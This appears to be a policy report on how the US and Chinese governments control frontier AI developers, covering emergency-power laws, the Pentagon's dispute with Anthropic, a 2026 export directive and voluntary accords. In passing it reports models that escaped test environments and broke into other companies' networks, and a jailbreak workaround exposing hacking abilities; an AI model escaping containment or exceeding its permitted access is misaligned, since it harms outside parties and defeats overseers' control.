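As of early December 2026, most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 11 December. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap spending law, moved the date from 30 September. The law took effect in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). If the Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A lapse would probably be short, since Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950, and the most recent lapse lasted from October to November 2025.

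A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This would restrain a president less than it seems, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Administration Regulations require a licence to send certain goods, software and data abroad. Showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. That is why a June 2026 directive on two Claude models covered Anthropic's foreign-national employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

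These rules can make a model very hard to sell, but they do not give the government a copy of it or forbid Americans to use it. They also generally exempt software that its developer has published for anyone to use, so they do little to restrict open-weight models.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze foreign-owned property after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A president could use it to cut a developer off from foreign investors or customers, but it is poorly suited to an American company with American customers. The Supreme Court also struck down the core of the tariffs that Trump imposed under the act, which suggests that the Court will not read large new powers into it.

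The Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to authorising seizure. Section 606(c), a successor to the radio law the Navy relied on in 1917, lets the president shut down or take control of electronic "devices" in an emergency. Bullock and colleagues think these might include computers and servers, but they do not expect a president to use the section that way. According to Lawfare, neither law is a sound basis for making developers submit their models for vetting.

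### Secrecy and exclusion

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defence agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. The order lasts up to a year at a time in peacetime, and the inventor can claim compensation. The system works mainly through patent applications, so a developer can largely avoid it by not applying for a patent, and developers already protect their most valuable models as trade secrets.

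The nuclear secrecy rule has no such gap, since information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, suggest it as a model for classifying dangerous AI research. The present rule could cover a chatbot's description of a bomb design but not a better way to train a chatbot, so Congress would need a new law. That law could face the free-speech challenge that the courts never settled in the *Progressive* case. Mark and Scher expect judges to presume it unconstitutional unless the government proved a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Such a threat would be hard to prove for most AI research, because its dangers depend on what other people later build.

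The Pentagon can also exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts as a supply-chain risk under a law known as section 3252, and it used this power against Anthropic in 2026. The law firm Jones Walker points out that Congress designed the law to keep foreign adversaries out of military supply chains, not to punish an American company for its safety policies. Exclusion can deprive a developer of a lot of business but cannot force it to hand anything over. Rozenshtein adds that it is difficult to call a company a security risk while claiming that its product is essential.

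### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' managers stayed on but had to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and the case was named *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* after one of them (Lawfare, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*).

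In *Youngstown Sheet and Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. The majority said that his power to seize the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither gave it to him. In 1947 Congress had considered letting the government seize businesses to settle labour disputes but decided against it. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

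Two laws did allow some seizures, but Truman's lawyers admitted that he had not met their conditions. One was the original Defense Production Act, whose procedure they called too slow and cumbersome. Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* notes that Congress let the Act's requisition power expire the next year. A president today therefore has less power to requisition property than Truman had.

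The other law, a 1948 conscription act that is still in force, lets the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. A president might try to use it to seize a data centre, but a court would have to decide whether a law about plants, mines and "articles" covers AI models.

Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority and wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have relied on more than the majority's. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and sorted cases into three categories.

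| What Congress has done | The president's power | A likely AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | Moving to the front of the queue for an existing model |
| Neither authorised nor refused it | Uncertain, and dependent on events | Requiring safety tests before a model's release |
| Opposed it, openly or by implication | Weakest | Seizing a developer without a law that allows it |

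Jackson put the steel seizure in the weakest category. The uncertain category may explain why Trump's June 2026 order on testing frontier models relies on volunteers and says it creates no licensing requirement, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

### Property and speech

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, cites this requirement against Senator Sanders's plan for the public to take half of the largest AI firms. The duty to pay rarely stops an otherwise lawful taking, because owners can usually sue for payment afterwards, but the price for a leading developer could exceed the annual defence budget.

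A rule that restricts property without seizing it counts as a taking only in some cases. Judges consider, among other things, whether the rule upsets investors' reasonable expectations. *TakeTok*, an article in the University of Chicago Legal Forum about the TikTok ban, describes two old exceptions that let the government restrict contraband, or regulate property for national defence, without paying compensation. These exceptions would help a government that wanted to ban a model more than one that wanted to use it.

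Trade secrets can also count as property. The AI company xAI argued that a California law took its secrets by requiring it to publish information about its training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. xAI appealed (Lawfare). A developer forced to give up a whole model could easily show that its secrets were threatened.

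Free-speech arguments are more uncertain. After the Bernstein case on encryption, two appeal courts held that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, is partly expression, but that the government can regulate what the code does more freely than what it expresses. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers use them to discuss ideas with each other. They think it probably does not protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, because these instruct a machine and people can't read them as ideas. Critics could answer that a language model's function is to produce language, so its workings are hard to separate from its expression.

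Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's output as the speech of the person using it, not of the model. They think a licensing system could still survive in court if it had proper procedural safeguards. Forced retraining is legally riskier for the government. If choosing how a model behaves is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove the model's refusals would make the company express values it rejects. Rozenshtein considers this question unsettled.

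### If the president demanded a model's weights

Suppose the president orders a developer to give the Pentagon a copy of its best model's weights within a week, so that the Pentagon can run the model without the company's help.

The president's lawyers would probably rely on Title I of the Defense Production Act, because the president would then be acting under a law that Congress had passed. If the Act had lapsed, they would have to use weaker laws or the president's own constitutional powers, as Truman did.

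If Title I was in force, a court would ask whether it covers weights. The government has a good argument that it does, since the Act defines "materials" broadly enough to include products and related technical information. The company would reply that it sells access to the model, not the weights. The regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. This argument would be harder to make for a developer that had already installed its weights on a military network.

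The Congressional Research Service adds that the president must find that the material is scarce and critical, and that the armed forces cannot get it any other way without seriously disrupting civilian supplies. This test suits aluminium, because a tonne used in a bomber cannot also be used in a car. It suits an AI model less well, because the armed forces can take a copy of the file without reducing the supply to other customers. The government could answer that AI models are scarce in a different sense, because very few companies can build them.

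The judges would then have to decide what Congress intended. The company would argue that Congress once let presidents requisition property but dropped that power in 1953, so the order falls into Jackson's weakest category of presidential power. The government would reply that the order belongs in the strongest category, because Congress has kept the allocation power and renewed it dozens of times. Courts have lately been sceptical when officials claim vast powers from vague wording, which favours the company. The government would probably win if it wanted priority use of a model that the company already sells, but the company has the better argument against having to give up the weights permanently.

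Congress could settle most of the legal dispute over a takeover in advance. If a law allowed the president to requisition model weights, the company would be left to argue mainly about compensation. Congress could also limit the president's power. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Representative Sam Liccardo planned an amendment to stop federal agencies from retaliating against AI suppliers, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026).

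The company might not be able to wait for a final ruling. Rozenshtein expects a developer to obey under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary order, which can take only days. But if the company handed over its model weights, the Pentagon could copy the file before the judge ruled. To prevent that, the company would have to get the order before its deadline or risk prosecution for refusing. It might also give in before any of this happened because it believed the government's threat.

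### Staff who can leave

A court order can transfer a file or a building, but the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so the government could not make the company's researchers stay. The blogger jhallard, who worked at a frontier developer for several years, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a handful of specialists often make the difference between leading and falling behind. Many of these specialists are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor.

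In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, the government forces a company to remove a model's refusals. The company takes twice as long as usual to deliver the new version, three or four important people resign within a month, and further pressure drives away investors and customers. By the time the government has full control, the company is no longer at the frontier.

This is one insider's judgement, and governments have replaced unwilling experts before. When DuPont left the Hanford plutonium plant in 1946, General Electric took over. But General Electric mainly had to keep existing reactors running, whereas an AI developer's staff have to invent the next model.

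The Defense Production Act lets agencies recruit experts outside the normal civil service rules and at higher pay. It also lets them train a reserve of executives for emergencies, though the reserve had no active units when Bullock and colleagues wrote in 2024.

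## How far has US government control of frontier AI gone?

By early December 2026, the strongest control the US government had used on a frontier developer was an export order that took two Claude models off the market for eighteen days. Officials had not tried to seize a company, and no federal law required developers to get permission before releasing a model to Americans. President Trump had repealed an earlier requirement to report on new models, and a judge had partly blocked a ban on government purchases from Anthropic. A testing programme and a safety accord were voluntary.

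### The 2023 reporting duty and its repeal

In 2023 the Biden administration first obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers to test their systems before public release (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*). On 30 October that year, President Biden turned some of these commitments into a legal duty, using the Defense Production Act's power to demand information.

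The reporting duty was the lightest form of control on the scale. It covered any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protection of the model's weights against theft, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

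A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a rule that would have gone further by requiring companies to get a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

The reporting duty had already ended. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump repealed many of Biden's AI rules hours after returning to the White House on 20 January 2025. The duty had lasted less than fifteen months, during which AI models improved a great deal. If control rises with importance, the duty should have become stricter, but a change of president removed it altogether.

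### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company a deadline to agree. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it or label it a supply-chain risk if it refused.

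Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label. The label could cost Anthropic more than its own contract, because other military contractors would not be allowed to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, blocked both Trump's instruction and the label imposed under one of the laws. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the label under the other law while it considered the case. The rulings left Anthropic able to sell to civilian agencies but not to the Pentagon. Both were provisional, so neither settled whether the government may treat an American company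 this way.

The government was using its purchasing power, which is a weak form of control over a supplier with many other customers. Anthropic kept its two restrictions and continued to raise money from investors, so the state gained little control over it.

The dispute was about who decides how the armed forces use a model, and no new technical capability triggered it. But the model's importance still played a part, because the Pentagon would probably not have fought so hard over a product it could do without.

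### The order of 2 June

In April 2026, during the court fight, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws in much of the world's software. The company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and big technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about the model.

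The White House then drafted an order on testing such models. Trump cancelled the signing on 21 May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without ceremony. O'Brien reports that this version gave the government less time with each model than some in the industry had expected.

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to set up a testing system within sixty days. It has three main steps:

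1. The government runs classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to thirty days.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

The thirty days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer than a month.

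Companies could decline to take part. Levi and colleagues point out that the order sets no penalty for declining, but that doing so might make it harder to win government contracts. Most companies probably had little interest in declining, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order.

A clause in the order also states that its testing section does not authorize compulsory licensing of new models. This reassured some critics of regulation. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but feared that giving the NSA's director so much discretion would let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies such as Anthropic.

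On the scale, the order was a voluntary version of a reporting duty. The no-licensing clause protected developers less than it seemed to, because it limited only what officials could do under that section, and another clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require licences for two models.

### The export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

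Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were Anthropic's newest models in June 2026. Mythos 5 was stronger at cybersecurity and went only to selected organisations. Fable 5 was a version for the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He cited laws that let the government control exports of civilian technology with intelligence uses, but did not explain why these two models needed controls.

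The directive let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its foreign employees lost access too, including those working in the United States. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious the problem was. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. According to the statement, the method was narrow and had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other companies' public models could find without any bypass. The statement adds that outside testers, including the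 US government, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards and had found no method that worked broadly.

The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies testing the release had found a workaround that gave Fable 5's users the full hacking abilities of the stronger model, Mythos 5. If so, Anthropic had in effect put Mythos 5 on public sale. Anthropic later confirmed that the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

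Outsiders cannot easily settle this, since neither side published enough evidence to show how much the workaround could do. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to play it down. But the speed of the settlement suggests that officials came to think the company could manage the problem, because a model with an unfixable flaw of the kind they described would probably not have gone back on public sale within three weeks.

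Anthropic also objected to the procedure. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that withdrawing models over a single narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases across the industry, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak.

Two Democratic and two Republican representatives raised similar questions on 18 June. They asked Lutnick for the directive's legal basis, the technical evidence and the conditions for restoring access, and whether other companies' models could be next, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026).

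### How the directive ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cybersecurity firms and infrastructure operators. Fortune (2026) reported that the department's letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, the less powerful public version, which therefore stayed off the market. This makes sense if officials worried mainly about who was using the models.

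Four days later, the department dropped the licence requirement for both. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to proactively look for and address security problems, and to cooperate with the government on an AI protocol. Fable 5 began to return worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

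Some government influence remained. Anthropic could now release Mythos 5 to American organisations, but it said it would coordinate with the government before expanding access to other partners at home and abroad. This looks like a small ratchet effect, although Anthropic might have accepted a similar arrangement under the voluntary order.

The directive was legally an export control, which normally leaves a company free to sell at home, but it worked like a temporary ban on release because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones. Greenberg Traurig called it an escalation in the use of export controls and advised AI companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If developers build such checks, the next directive will probably cut off only foreign users. The government's power over sales to Americans would then be much weaker than it looked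 in June.

The directive is still the clearest US case of state control. Anthropic thought the order was wrong but obeyed it the same evening, withdrawing a product that it said hundreds of millions of people had access to. In February it had been able to refuse the Pentagon and carry on.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration. The White House had reportedly asked it to restrict the launch to approved partners. There was no public directive, so OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary. But the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market, and OpenAI could reasonably expect the same treatment if it refused.

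Five Democratic senators described both cases in the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), dated 3 August. They complained that nobody could predict which models the government would restrict, or why, and warned that customers might switch to Chinese models that seemed more dependable. They did not object to the government acting, and thought it might have had real security concerns. They pointed out that OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into another company's network.

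In one of their nine questions, on informal pressure, they asked what legal authority officials had for telling a developer to modify a model under the threat of an export control, and how officials recorded such requests. If a government can get changes this way, a list of its formal orders will understate its control. It will also be hard to tell how often this happens, because a developer that complies has little reason to announce it.

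### The September accord

Over the summer, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had reached outside systems during tests. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the period as the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. The administration responded much more gently than it had in June.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of checks that the companies promised to set up:

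- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use
- an internal team to check that those controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the rest

The accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but called it only "a start". The text also says it might make sense to put the measures into law one day.

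The accord falls outside the scale of state control because even its auditors report to the company's board, not the government. Under a reporting duty, officials would at least learn how a model's tests had gone.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House has since put a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, in charge of following up the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson are vice chairs. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 3 December the White House published deadlines that the Force had agreed with the companies. The published list names SpaceX instead of xAI.

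| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Apply minimum standards of its own to those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check its compliance |

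These promises are more useful than the accord alone, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But they are still voluntary, each company chooses its own auditor, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A developer could meet every December deadline without changing how it trains or releases a model.

As of early December, the Force had no published power to compel anyone and had obtained only promises. Its members may have more influence than this suggests, since they belong to an administration that has already used export controls against one of the six companies. If a company faced consequences for missing a deadline, the accord would start to look like regulation.

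### The bills in Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by early December, though its proposals had grown much stronger. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would have required the Department of Energy to test powerful models before they went on sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, but the bill did not pass.

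Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that Claude Mythos's hacking abilities had moved her to back a federal bill, according to LawAI. In July she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set one national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. It would have required safety reports and checks by licensed outside organisations, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026).

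Senators were negotiating a bill of their own. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their September draft would have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Other senators proposed a "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, but none of these bills had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the day of the accord, the Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

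After the midterm elections, members of Congress proposed three stronger bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a testing system, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the July version of the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft.

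| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Trahan |
| Who tests the models | Government staff inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main rule | Models must meet government safety standards | No release without approval | No binding federal safety standards |
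| Nearest form of control | Licensing, plus limits on development | Licensing | Reporting duties, plus a power to block |
| Stage in early December | Discussion draft | Introduced on 3 December | Revised bill |

Hashim and colleagues are only partly right to say that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The administration decided when Fable 5 could return, and probably influenced the launch of GPT-5.6, but it officially rejects compulsory approval. The MONITOR Act would require approval for every advanced model, including those from companies that have no dispute with the government.

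The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, would extend government control furthest. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the sponsors' outline on 19 November. The outline proposed safety frameworks, incident reports, fines and emergency power to stop dangerous models. Under the later draft, government staff would test models before a company used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

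The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, or how much computing and other resources go into them. The center could also require human oversight of the work, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The June directive and the MONITOR Act both concern the release of models, whereas these powers would give the state a say over what companies may build.

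Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after eighteen months, but the emergency power to halt a model would apply almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the Act's biggest problem, given how quickly AI advances. All three bills, like Sanders's bill on public stakes, will lapse if they do not pass before January 2027. Democrats will control both houses from then, which improves the chances of new versions, but Trump could still veto them.

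### How much control was left by December

| Date | Step | Nearest form of control | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Reports on the largest models | Reporting duty | Trump repealed it in January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Licences to export closed models' weights | Export control | Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply |
| February 2026 | Ban on buying from Anthropic | Purchasing power | A judge blocked part of it in March |
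| 2 June 2026 | Early access for up to thirty days | Voluntary reporting | Voluntary from the start |
| 12 June 2026 | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control that worked like a ban on release | Lifted after eighteen days, in return for commitments |
| 26 June 2026 | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Informal pressure | OpenAI complied |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | None | Companies agreed to deadlines in December |

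Of these steps, only the reporting duty and the June directive placed a legal requirement on a frontier developer that took effect, and both had ended by December 2026. Formally, the federal government then had less control over frontier models than in 2024, when developers had to report their safety tests, even though the models had become far more capable.

No developer withdrew a leading model on federal orders in 2024, but in 2026 Anthropic withdrew two and OpenAI held one back. The export laws that made this possible are still in force. State control therefore grew in practice, but it depended on officials' willingness to use old powers in new ways.

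The United States started with reporting, dropped it, required permission for two models for less than three weeks, and then returned to voluntary promises. This path also differs from the steady progression predicted in The Cairo Review.

### Capability or politics

The best evidence for the claim is that the Trump administration changed direction without a change of president or party. In 2025 it removed Biden's controls. In 2026, within about ten weeks of the announcement of Claude Mythos, it set up a testing programme and restricted two models. This change is hard to explain without AI's new hacking abilities, which had alarmed the Treasury as well as the security agencies. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, complained that the administration had belatedly seen the need to rebuild something it had hastily dismantled.

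Capability also explains which models the government chose. The June directive covered Anthropic's two newest models but not its older ones, which makes punishing the company an unlikely motive. The warning came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. OpenAI had no similar quarrel with the administration, but it also limited its next model after talks with officials.

The government held discussions with OpenAI, but on a Friday evening it sent Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties. Personal and political disputes may explain the difference. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" of Trump's supporters. A more innocent explanation is that officials had more reason to hurry with Fable 5, which was already in public use when they learned of the workaround, than with a model OpenAI had not yet released.

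The Pentagon dispute fits the political explanation better. Anthropic's two restrictions caused it, and a judge thought the government had probably retaliated against the company for its views. The 2025 repeal was also political. In both cases the government changed its policy without a jump in AI capability to explain the change.

The events after June fit the claim least well. Models kept improving, and several broke into outside systems during tests, yet the government moved from a compulsory order to a voluntary accord. If control depended only on capability, it should have tightened again in September. Trump's dislike of regulation and his wish to stay ahead of China seem to have mattered more, as they had in May when he cancelled the signing of the testing order.

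Supporters of the claim could reply that governments need time to respond, and that December's strong bills are the delayed result of the summer's failures. When Jacobs presented the SAFE AI Act, she did cite models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies. But bills are easy to propose, and none of these had yet come to a vote.

Advances in capability therefore explain fairly well why Washington acted in 2026 and which models it restricted, but they explain much less well how strict its measures were or how long they lasted. Nothing in this record supports the separate claim that control grows as cost rises. To justify their actions, officials cited hacking, military use and competition with China, never the expense of building a model.

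## How do China and other governments control frontier AI?

China's government controls AI developers more tightly than the US government does, although most of China's leading developers are privately owned. It can block a chatbot's release to the Chinese public, undo a company's sale to foreigners and stop some engineers from leaving the country. Most other governments have no leading developer to control. They can keep a foreign model out of their markets, but they cannot force a foreign company to keep supplying one. Several are therefore paying for their own computing centres and models.

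### Registration and security reviews

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This requirement covers almost any chatbot. The search company Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone at the end of that month, after receiving approval. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

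On the scale of control, this is close to licensing, which the United States had not adopted by December 2026. But the Chinese rules are largely about censorship, and the government introduced them when Chinese models were well behind American ones. They probably reflect how the government treats any new medium more than they reflect AI's strategic importance.

The regulator can also investigate how a company handles data. It began reviewing the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021, days after Didi sold shares in New York, and fined it about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) a year later. The evidence that it investigates AI developers is weaker. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) cites a September report that the regulator was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers, on suspicion of passing users' requests to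 Anthropic's Claude.

### Golden shares and state money

The best-documented golden share is in ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot. In April 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained a seat on its board. ByteDance was then known for video and news apps, so the state probably wanted influence over media more than over AI.

DeepSeek, whose cheap R1 model surprised American developers in 2025, took no outside investment until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had also started the hedge fund that paid for everything. In June 2026, DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, reports that Liang contributed 20 billion yuan himself and stayed firmly in charge.

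The state reportedly got special terms. The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* cites a report that other investors had to join a partnership managed by Liang, received no votes and could not sell for five years. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund. It put about $150 million directly into DeepSeek and kept its votes and its freedom to sell, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Start-Up DeepSeek Closes $7.4 Bn Funding Round*.

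At a valuation above $50 billion, that money would buy about 0.3% of the company. A stake that small carries too few votes to decide anything by itself, and the reports mention no veto, so this is not clearly a golden share. Still, the state fund got better terms than Tencent, which was considering an investment about nine times as large.

More state money then went into DeepSeek. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions joined a second funding round of nearly $16 billion. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that registration records list the state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the new investors.

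The state's share of investment is also rising across Chinese technology. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, links the increase to the retreat of Western venture capital and Chinese private wealth. Because the state's share grew as private investors withdrew, this supports the claim that state control grows with cost better than the American record does. But the figures cover far more than AI, and most of the money in DeepSeek's first funding round seems to have come from Liang and private companies.

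The state also pays for computing. In July 2025 Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers towards companies' computing bills. The Cairo Review describes a wider push for state-owned companies to build large computing platforms and for the government to buy and lease computing services. This support gives small developers that rely on it a reason to please officials, but that reason is much weaker for a company that can raise $16 billion.

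Procurement may give governments less control over AI developers than it seems to. In February 2025, Shenzhen's Futian district introduced 70 "digital employees" based on DeepSeek's model to help with official work. Anyone can download that model for free, so a district can use it without a contract with DeepSeek. A district that does so has no payments to withhold.

### Party members, travel and foreign buyers

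Chinese law requires companies to support the activities of Communist Party organisations, and the party's own rules call for an organisation wherever three or more party members work. ByteDance has had a party committee since 2017. It is much harder to find out what these committees do, and there is little public evidence that any of them has decided which models a developer builds or releases.

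China tightened its travel controls in 2026. InternetUA, relaying Bloomberg, reports that officials have restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek since the start of the year. By September, the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short trips. These accounts rely on unnamed sources.

A related published rule has, since 15 September, let the Chinese government stop citizens from leaving the country if they endanger "industrial or technological security" or break the rules on technology exports, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said that outsiders would not know how widely officials apply the rule until there were cases.

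The clearest use of state power came in April 2026, when China's state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports. Manus had already moved abroad but was still within the government's reach. In June the government issued broader rules on overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

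### A milder export plan

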